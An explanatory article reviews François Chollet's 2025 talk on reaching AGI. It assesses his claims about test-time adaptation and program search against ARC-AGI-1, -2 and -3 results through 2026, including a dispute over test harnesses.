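# François Chollet's 2025 talk "How We Get to AGI"

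## What did Chollet claim in the talk?

François Chollet gave the talk *How We Get to AGI* on 16 June 2025 at AI Startup School, a San Francisco event run by the startup investor Y Combinator. Chollet created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests for AI systems begun in 2019. The talk was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with at least two definitions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop use to run yearly competitions on the tests, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Others define it as a system that can do most economically valuable work.

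For some years, AI laboratories had improved their language models mainly by enlarging pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of data. Chollet argued that this alone does not produce general intelligence. He said the turning point came in 2024, when researchers took up test-time adaptation, methods that let a system change its own state or build a new procedure for the particular problem it faces. He expects that reaching general intelligence will also require combining deep learning with program search, in which a computer looks through possible programs for one that reproduces given examples. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in January 2025 that Chollet and Knoop had launched a laboratory, Ndea, where Chollet is pursuing this combination.

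Y Combinator published the recording, which runs about 35 minutes, on 3 July 2025 with a short description (*François Chollet*, 2025). The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* is a press report of the talk, and getAbstract's *François Chollet* (2025) is a longer summary. Chollet made much the same argument in speaker notes from October 2024 and in the 2025 edition of his textbook, and both are more exact than the summaries on several points.

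### Intelligence as a ratio

Chollet's case against scale rests on his definition of intelligence. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made digest of the talk, gives it as how efficiently a system uses past information to deal with novelty and uncertainty. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, expresses this as a ratio between the information a system has, from experience or from knowledge it started with, and its future operating area, the set of new situations in which it will act appropriately. The more new situations a system can handle with a given amount of information, the more intelligent it is.

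Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after twenty hands and the other after twenty million. They would score the same on a test of skill at that game, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's ratio. To measure the ratio, Deep Learning with Python recommends holding a system's knowledge and experience fixed and then testing it on tasks its creators could not have anticipated.

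The idea comes from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which describes intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The paper defines this formally using algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The measure applies to a chosen scope, the range of tasks that matter. For each task, a system scores higher the further it had to generalise beyond what it already knew to become skilled, and lower the more priors (built-in knowledge) and experience it had. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, says that AI needs a workable definition and a quantitative measure of intelligence, and calls Chollet's "a good step in this direction".

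So skill at any number of tasks does not prove intelligence. Chollet illustrated this in the talk with a comparison from the October 2024 notes, published as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). A road network takes people between a fixed set of places, while a road-building company can connect new places as the need arises. A trained model's skills are like the network, and intelligence is like the company. He wrote that calling the network intelligent confuses a process with its output.

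Chollet traced the disagreement to two founders of AI research. He attributed to Marvin Minsky the view that AI should aim for machines that do the tasks people do, which makes economic value the natural measure of progress. He attributed to John McCarthy the view that it should aim for machines that handle problems nobody prepared them for. Chollet sided with McCarthy because he thought Minsky's goal leads only to automation, while McCarthy's leads to invention. According to the machine transcript excerpted in bigdegenenergy's *François Chollet* (2025), he said that "search is what unlocks invention beyond just automation".

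Someone who holds the Minsky view can accept all of this and still object that if a model has trained on nearly everything, it doesn't matter how well it handles the rest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection with Chollet in a June 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Chollet answered that the world changes every day, so nobody can train a system in advance on everything it will encounter. Many insects get by on behaviour that evolution hardcoded because their surroundings are stable enough, but humans needed general intelligence because theirs were not.

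Patel also had a counterexample. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a dictionary and grammar of a language that has fewer than 200 living speakers and wasn't in its training data, and the model could then translate it. The model seemed to have learned something new quickly, and the ability to do so seemed to come from pre-training. That October, Chollet's general explanation for such feats was that a language model fetches a program it has already memorised and applies it to the prompt. Performance alone seldom shows which description is right, because it is hard to know what a model has in effect seen before. This is why Chollet is interested in a test made only of new problems.

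### Why he distrusts exams

Chollet argued that AI researchers had taken tests made for people and read the scores as if a person had earned them. A student's good exam mark suggests understanding because no student can memorise every question that might come up, and a teacher who suspects cramming can check by setting a new problem. Language models can memorise far more than any student, so a good score is weaker evidence that they understand.

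He explains the "scaling laws" in the same way. These are measured patterns in which larger models with more training data do predictably better on benchmarks. If a benchmark rewards memorised solutions, a bigger memory will raise the score, so the improvement is little evidence of intelligence. Patel read him a school problem about fractions of a class of 30 pupils, from a benchmark on which models were already scoring 95%, and Chollet called it a memorisation test. A model can store a template for that kind of problem, insert the new numbers and compute the answer. He was willing to call that reasoning, but a different and much easier kind than putting together a new method for a problem that matches no stored template.

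His best evidence for this was that models failed on slightly altered problems. In the October 2024 notes, Knoop and Chollet describe models that could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, but only for the shifts common in online examples. A model that had learned the method could decode any shift. This shows that the 2024 models lacked a general method for ciphers, but not that every high exam score comes from memory.

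His other argument, which does not depend on what models memorise, is that whoever optimises a single measure of success will achieve it at the expense of everything the measure leaves out. Deep Learning with Python calls this the shortcut rule. Chollet brought up two cases in the talk. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for the most accurate film-recommendation system but never used it because it was too complex and too costly to run. In the 1970s the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed chess as a goal for AI because chess seemed to call for perception, reasoning and study, but researchers learned little about the human mind when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Chollet concludes that a field that sets itself fixed tasks will get machines that do only those tasks.

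### What an ARC puzzle asks for

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 test, was his attempt at a better target. It measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems one has not prepared for, and each puzzle follows its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of small grids, each with an input and its correct output, and must produce the output for a new input. The invented example below is simpler than most real puzzles. Each digit stands for a colour, except 0, which marks an empty cell.

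```
First demonstration

  input       output
  0 3 0       0 3 0
  0 0 0       0 3 0
  0 0 0       0 3 0

Second demonstration

  input       output
  0 0 0       0 0 0
  5 0 0       5 0 0
  0 0 0       5 0 0

Test input

  0 0 0 7
  0 2 0 0
  0 0 0 0
  0 0 0 0
```

After the first pair, two rules are still possible: the coloured cell may fill its whole column, or it may run down to the bottom edge. The second pair rules out the first reading, because the cell above the 5 stays empty. It also shows that neither the colour nor the column matters. The test grid is larger and holds two coloured cells, which neither demonstration did, so the solver has to carry the rule over to a case it has not seen. The answer is:

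```
  0 0 0 7
  0 2 0 7
  0 2 0 7
  0 2 0 7
```

According to Deep Learning with Python, a real task usually comes with three or four demonstrations, and the test-taker gets three attempts at the answer. The ARC Prize competition allows two attempts. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the notion of an object, not language or school learning. This keeps the priors in his ratio roughly equal for everyone who takes the test. In the competition that Knoop and Chollet describe, the official score came from 100 private puzzles, attempted under limits on computing power and time.

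The Decoder reports Chollet as saying that humans consistently score above 95%. But a year earlier he told Patel that any smart person should reach 90 to 95%, and that the average people his team had tested scored about 85%, so the higher figure describes able solvers. He also conceded in that interview that a lab might train a model on millions of similar puzzles and benefit from the overlap, in which case a high score would again partly reflect memory.

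### What had changed since the 2024 interview

Chollet had already said much of this in the June 2024 interview. He argued then that skill is not intelligence, that the usual benchmarks reward memory, and that the approaches doing well on ARC leaned towards program search. He also said that one of the key limitations of ordinary language models was that they were frozen when people used them. The researcher Jack Cole had reached 35% on ARC with a small language model by fine-tuning a copy of it on each puzzle as it came up. Chollet said such a model would score 1 or 2% without that step.

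Patel replied that many believers in scale agreed that AI needs to adapt at the moment of use, but expected this ability to be easy to add to a large pre-trained model. Chollet disagreed, saying of adaptation, "It is everything."

He did change his position on two points, the first being how soon a system built on a language model would do well. He was "pretty skeptical" that one would reach 80% within a year, and *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, a commentary on the interview, records his view that existing methods had reached a plateau. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed 80% that December, at great expense, and Chollet said it showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence. Whether this refuted his forecast depends on whether o3 counts as a language model or as the departure from language models that he had been asking for. Either way, the people Patel was speaking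 for had been closer on the timing.

He also revised what a high score would mean. In a clip from the same interview, titled *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI* (Patel, 2024), Chollet was asked whether 80% within a year would amount to AGI and answered "quite possibly yes". By 2025 he was treating ARC-AGI-1 as a test of whether a system has any fluid intelligence at all, and pointing to harder successors. Critics can fairly call that moving the goalposts. But he had warned in the interview that one would have to look at how a model got its 80%, and efficiency had been part of his definition since 2019, so he did not invent his complaint about o3's cost as an excuse after the event.

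### The claims to check

Chollet appears to have given no date for AGI in the talk. Neither The Decoder nor getAbstract reports one, and the only future date in either account is that of his next test. The October 2024 notes are just as vague, with AGI "pretty far" away and no year attached. The nearest thing to a milestone in getAbstract's account is Ndea's first goal, a system that masters ARC starting from no knowledge of it. The talk therefore offers no timeline to score, but it does make six claims definite enough to compare with later events:

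1. Larger-scale pre-training does not by itself give a system fluid intelligence.
2. Test-time adaptation does give a system some fluid intelligence.
3. ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, remains far out of reach of current systems.
4. ARC-AGI-3 will come out in 2026 and will test agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals in an unfamiliar interactive environment.
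5. AGI needs two types of abstraction, one that recognises likeness by degree (Type 1) and one that matches exact structure (Type 2), and program search guided by deep learning is the way to join them.
6. A system built in this way could make inventions and scientific discoveries independently.

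## Was test-time adaptation the turning point?

As his main evidence against scale, Chollet said that language models grew about 50,000-fold after 2019, while their scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to about 10%, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He said people score above 95%.

The starting point is right. In the first public contest on the puzzles, in 2020, no deep-learning entry scored above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% when researchers simply gave it the puzzles. The 50,000 figure is harder to check, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5. It is plausible if it refers to the computing power used for training, but it is unlikely to refer to parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and 50,000 times that would be 75 trillion, far more than the trillion-scale models of 2025.

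The two scores are less certain. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Jeremy Berman, a contest entrant, put the best language models at 18% and people at 85%. His figure for people matches the average Chollet gave Patel. The higher figure for people is based on only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). With Berman's numbers, the gap between people and models shrinks from about 85 points to 67. Even so, the models improved very little for so much extra training, so the comparison holds up, at least for models that answer without working anything out first.

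### Three ways to adapt

Chollet grouped three methods under test-time adaptation, and they work quite differently.

Test-time training changes the model itself. Take the earlier puzzle in which a coloured cell runs down to the bottom edge, and suppose it comes with three demonstrations. The system does not know the answer to the test input, but it does know the answers to the demonstrations, so it can turn them into practice puzzles. It hides the output of one demonstration and uses the other two as examples. Doing this for each demonstration in turn gives three practice puzzles. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each, or 24, and ten random colour swaps for each of those make 240. Here is one demonstration before and after a quarter-turn clockwise and a swap of colour 3 for colour 8:

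```
Original

  input       output
  0 3 0       0 3 0
  0 0 0       0 3 0
  0 0 0       0 3 0

Turned and recoloured

  input       output
  0 0 0       0 0 0
  0 0 8       8 8 8
  0 0 0       0 0 0
```

In the second version the colour runs to the left edge. Every grid in that practice puzzle is rotated by the same amount, so the puzzle still has one consistent rule. The system trains briefly on all 240, adjusting the weights it learned in pre-training to bring its outputs closer to the right answers, and then attempts the real test input. It restores its original weights before the next puzzle. Some systems also answer several rotated copies of the test input, rotate the answers back and choose the most common one.

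Program synthesis can work without changing the model's weights. The system writes candidate programs, runs them on the demonstrations and keeps those that give the right outputs. In the same puzzle, a program that fills the whole column would fail the second demonstration, so the system would discard it. Berman had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions, ranked them by their results on the demonstrations and used the best to develop better ones. This scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, he kept the loop but replaced Python with English instructions, because many of the rules were too awkward to write as code. Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that a second model follows each set of instructions on the demonstrations, so he can still measure which works best.

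The third method is a long chain of thought, in which a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Laboratories strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers. Chollet and colleagues interpret the chain as a program written in ordinary language for the task. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. The extra length leaves room to try a rule, find that it fails on a demonstration and try another. Of the three methods, this one fits the idea of test-time adaptation least well, because the model's weights stay fixed and no separate computer runs the "program". Whether the model has adapted or has only used a skill it already had depends partly on how one describes the process.

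### What o3 showed

The turning point Chollet describes came with reasoning models. On 20 December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of OpenAI's o3 on its blog. On the semi-private set, which the Foundation shows only to the commercial systems it tests, o3 scored 75.7% at the lower of two computing settings and 87.5% at the higher, which used 172 times as much computing. The Foundation first estimated that the lower setting cost about $20 a puzzle, and later estimates put the higher one at about $4,500.

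OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on about three quarters of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for training, so this broke no rule, but it makes the jump from GPT-4.5 harder to attribute to reasoning alone. OpenAI also never released the version that scored 87.5%. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, which the Foundation measured at 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium effort.

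The released model may be better evidence for Chollet than the preview, because it was an ordinary commercial product and still scored about five times as high as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had introduced as its largest model. The high cost also came down within a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for about $12 each, mostly because it ran far fewer attempts in parallel.

### Does everything that works adapt?

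Chollet went further and said that every approach that does well on ARC adapts at test time. The contest results fit this claim, since test-time training produced the top scores in 2024 and 2025, and Berman's entries searched for programs at test time.

A sharper test is to remove pre-training and keep the adaptation. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone to find its shortest description, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. Chollet and colleagues report that it scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters. It drafts an answer, revises it up to 16 times and scores 45%. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1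 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch on the public puzzles and the demonstrations from the test puzzles, and matched that score in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

So tiny systems that adapt beat GPT-4.5, an enormous model that does not. This is the best evidence for Chollet's view, but the comparison is uneven because the small systems only do ARC puzzles, while GPT-4.5 is a general model. The scores also come from different sets of puzzles, and ARC Prize warned in 2024 that ARC-AGI-1's sets seemed to differ in difficulty.

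The claim is also hard to disprove. Once weight updates, program search and long reasoning all count as adaptation, the only possible counterexample is a model that answers almost at once. Gemini 3 Pro came close on the puzzle it solved with 96 tokens. If models come to solve most new puzzles that way, Chollet will have to give up the claim or define "adaptation" so broadly that it covers nearly any computation.

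### What ARC-AGI-2 added

The Foundation had its own doubts about ARC-AGI-1 because simple methods could solve many of the puzzles, which made a middling score weak evidence of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but evens out the difficulty and makes the rules more complex. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) mentions symbols whose meaning the solver must work out, and rules that act in combination. In such a puzzle, the falling colour might turn right when it meets a grey cell, and a marker in the corner might show which colours fall at all. A solver who found only one of these rules would get the whole answer wrong.

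People can still solve all of these puzzles without training. Chollet and colleagues say that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This does not mean that a typical person would score 100%.

At the time of the talk, plain language models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 and o3 scored a few percent. CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model, which use no pre-training, did little better, at 4% and 8%. Adaptation had been enough to score 50% or more on ARC-AGI-1 but helped very little on ARC-AGI-2, so Chollet's claim that it gives a system *some* fluid intelligence was about right.

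Scores later rose. The 2025 figures below come from ARC Prize (2025), and the figure for GPT-6.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. The figure for Fields Model, contestant Yi-Chia Chen's system, comes from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, 2025 contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
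| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | about $30 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, 2026 contest winner | 91.25% | – |

The contest scores come from the private set and the Foundation's scores for commercial models come from the semi-private set, so a difference of a few points between a contest score and a commercial one means little. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, which leaves hardly any room to tell the leading models apart. The benchmark had been almost impossible at the time of the talk and was nearly solved about 17 months later.

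### How the contest winners did it

The contests run on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and are much stricter than the commercial tests. Entries run offline, so they can't use commercial models. In 2025 each entry had four modest graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), written by a team that entered. The target score was 85%.

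The 2025 winner was NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They started from the ARChitects' 2024 entry, which already used test-time training, and generated large numbers of artificial puzzles to train on beforehand. Their main model had 4 billion parameters, which NVIDIA noted in its account of the win was small by commercial standards. They combined it with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model. During the contest, the main model trained further on each new puzzle's demonstrations.

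The ARChitects came second in 2025 with 16.53%. Their new model could repeatedly revise its own answer grid, and it scored each candidate answer from several perspectives. MindsAI, in third place with 12.64%, combined test-time training with many altered copies of each puzzle. All three teams adapted at test time, but they also prepared heavily. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes more than 2.3 million artificial puzzles made for a model of about 200 million parameters. Chollet had conceded to Patel that this kind of preparation could inflate a score.

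Faisal reports that the Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December, with four teams above 85% and Chen first at 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal attributes the year's gains broadly to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not describe how Fields Model works, so the score alone is little evidence for or against Chollet's explanation.

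It does not fit easily with what Chollet and colleagues at the Foundation wrote in January 2026, that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching 85% but doing so *efficiently* still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later, four teams had reached 85% offline, within the contest's limits. Either researchers found the new ideas quickly or engineering achieved more than the Foundation expected.

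Two other entries from 2026 show how far adaptation can go on a small scale. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the 2025 winning score. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that searches for the shortest program that accounts for each puzzle's demonstrations. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC's 2025 system, it reached 31.53% on Kaggle, so the search solved some puzzles that the neural network missed.

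### Refinement loops

The successful systems of 2025 all used what the Foundation calls a refinement loop. A system proposes a solution, checks it, uses the result to improve the solution, and repeats. Berman's search is a loop of this kind, and Chollet and colleagues count test-time training as another, in which the system improves the model's weights.

The startup Poetiq showed that a loop can also be put around a finished commercial model. Its software has the model write code for a puzzle, runs the code, checks the output and has the model fix any errors, then combines several independent runs. With Gemini 3 Pro, the software raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, at nearly 40 times the cost. With GPT-5.2, it reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. Nobody retrained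 either model, so the improvement came entirely from work on each puzzle, as Chollet's account predicts. But the loop needs demonstrations to check against, which many real problems lack.

### Is this really different from scale?

Patel's side of the 2024 argument could reply that a reasoning model's ability to adapt is itself a product of training. Such a model is a large pre-trained model with reinforcement learning on top, and both stages are finished before anyone shows it a puzzle. Poetiq's loop also needed a strong model inside it, and the systems with no pre-training fell to single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI previewed o3 only six months after Patel's interview, which fits the expectation that adaptation would be easy to add.

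Chollet can reply that he called pre-training insufficient by itself, not useless, and GPT-4.5 supports this. The defence is fair, but it makes his claim modest. The leading laboratories were already selling reasoning models by June 2025, so he was explaining a change that had happened more than predicting one. His view that adaptation mattered most has held up better than his doubt that it would be easy to add.

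Chollet and his colleagues at the Foundation concluded that AI reasoning still depends on what a model knows. They found that current systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the pre-training data covers the subject well and something can check the answers. They argue that people are not limited in this way. If they are right, the reasoning models of 2025 could adapt only to tasks close to what they had already learned, which is much less than the general ability Chollet was asking for.

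They also suspected that models had been trained on ARC data. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as bare numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose.

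Knowing the colour code does not solve a puzzle whose rule is new, and the Foundation still credited the models with "non-zero fluid intelligence". But even without leaked answers, if the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, a model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles has little left to work out. The Foundation said it did not know how much this had raised scores. It matters a great deal under Chollet's own definition of intelligence, which discounts a score for relevant experience. The scores above 90% in 2026 are therefore better evidence of skill at ARC-AGI-2 than of fluid intelligence.

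## What did he say ARC-AGI-3 would test, and how did AI systems do on it?

Chollet said that ARC-AGI-3, due in 2026, would put AI systems into games they had never seen, without telling them the controls, the rules or the goal. In ARC's grid puzzles, by contrast, solvers know from the start that they have to fill in one missing grid. A system would score well on ARC-AGI-3 only if it won in few actions.

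In July 2025, a month after the talk, the ARC Prize Foundation released three games as a developer preview and kept three more hidden for a 30-day contest. The winner, Tufa Labs' StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up built a map of the game states it had reached. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes both entries as exploring widely in the hope of winning by chance. ARC Prize's earlier *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* had already acknowledged that some of the games were too easy to beat this way. For the full version, the Foundation had a program make a million random moves in each game and required that they not beat any level after the first.

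The full version came out on 25 March 2026 with 135 games. The Foundation published 25 of them, kept 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and reserved 55 for the offline contest. Chollet was right about the date and the format, though he was announcing his own organisation's plans.

### What a player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game allows some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. A game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

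Here is an invented game, simpler than the real ones. The first screen shows a blue square, a yellow patch, a wall whose only gap is blocked by a red bar, and a white outline on the far side. The player presses a key to find out what it does, and the blue square moves up. The Foundation calls this exploration. When the square touches the yellow patch, the red bar disappears. Modelling is concluding that yellow patches open red bars, a rule that predicts what will happen next. The outline is the same size as the blue square, so the aim is probably to put the square inside it. Working that out is goal-setting. The last ability is planning and execution, which here means finding a short route via the patch and changing it if something goes wrong. The next level might have two bars, with each patch opening one and closing the other.

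A model gets the grid as text, along with a prompt that tells it little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

### The human baseline

The Foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished, and could try each game only once. According to the technical report, there were 486 participants and 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them had finished.

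When ARC Prize announced that humans score 100%, it meant that people can solve every game, though a typical person does not solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. The private games are harder.

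For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed it. Until April 2026 the baseline was the second-best player's count, but the Foundation found that with that baseline, one lucky early choice could decide a level's score.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, then:

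```
level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

game score  = (1 × level 1 score + 2 × level 2 score + ... + n × level n score)
              ÷ (1 + 2 + ... + n)
```

A level the agent does not finish scores zero. The 1.15 cap limits how much an agent can gain by beating people on one level, and a second cap keeps each game's score from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

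If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, its efficiency is one half, so it scores 25% for the level. If it does the same on the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the fifth, its game score is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or about 17%. An agent that matched the human baseline on the same four levels and failed the fifth would score 67%.

Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. The Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. In a six-level game, an agent that finished only the first level, just within that limit, would score about 0.2%. A model with an overall score that low might be finishing the first level of every game very slowly, or doing well in a few games and failing the rest.

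Only actions in the game count. A model can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best commercial model on launch day, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. After the Foundation changed the baseline in April, its technical report listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%.

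The Foundation then examined 160 runs by two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and published its analysis on 1 May. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation sorted the errors into three recurring patterns and used them to explain why both models still scored below 1%. That explanation soon needed revising because OpenAI traced part of the problem to the test software.

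This software, called a harness, passes the game to the model, stores what the model may remember and carries out its moves. The Foundation now uses a standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and a provider adapter, which uses the memory features of the company that made the model. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later ones come from Faisal.

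| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable comes from ARC Prize's results table, which does not list the harness used for each score. It is probably an adapter score, since the same table gives Argon's adapter score.

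Smaller models did far worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same tests. Skill at the grid puzzles did not carry over to the games, which supports Chollet's view that the new test measures something the old ones did not.

Scores in the offline contest rose nearly as fast. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Tufa had also won the contest's mid-year prize with a system called The Duck. According to ARC Prize's announcement of that prize, The Duck runs a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which plays by writing and running Python code. It examines the board as an image or as text, as needed, and drops its oldest messages when its memory fills up. The team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse. Contest entries can be built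 specially for these games, so Tufa's score does not mean its system is as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard harness.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI set out its complaint on 29 July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. After every move, the Foundation's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 screens.

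OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised a long record instead of letting the harness cut it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The Decoder compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored, a record at the time. This favours OpenAI because the public games are easier, which is partly why the Foundation keeps them off its official leaderboard.

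The Foundation had chosen a bare harness because it wanted to test the model rather than the skill of the people who wrote the software around it. It argued that a generally intelligent system would not need special help with each new kind of task. It also had evidence that such help can produce misleading scores. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation took this as proof that custom harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The example is weaker than it looks, because only two of fourteen people finished the second game.

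Unlike Duke's harness, OpenAI's settings were not designed for ARC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that general settings open to every customer were fair, even if they made companies harder to compare, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The Foundation has since published scores from both the standard harness and the adapter. The standard harness now lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long records.

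Which score is the better measure depends on whether memory is part of the test. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues listed memory among the abilities ARC-AGI-3 would require, which would mean that an adapter does some of the model's work for it. But the technical report doesn't include memory in its four abilities, and human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies.

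Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many reports mistakenly compare Astra's 99.9%, which used the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which used the standard harness. On the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, still a very large gain for a few months. Constantin also notes that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best standard score. The article's title overstates the harness's role, though, because OpenAI's two settings had raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, and on easier games, so most of the remaining gap must come from the model.

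### Did the models gain the missing ability?

Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models were lost in these games because they rely on memorisation and retrieval, whereas "a human is never lost". His own Foundation's data contradict the claim about humans, since some testers failed to finish even the first level of a game. His explanation for the models' failure was reasonable given scores below 1%, but it is hard to reconcile with later results. Less than six months after the launch, Astra was finishing most of the hidden games, and ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

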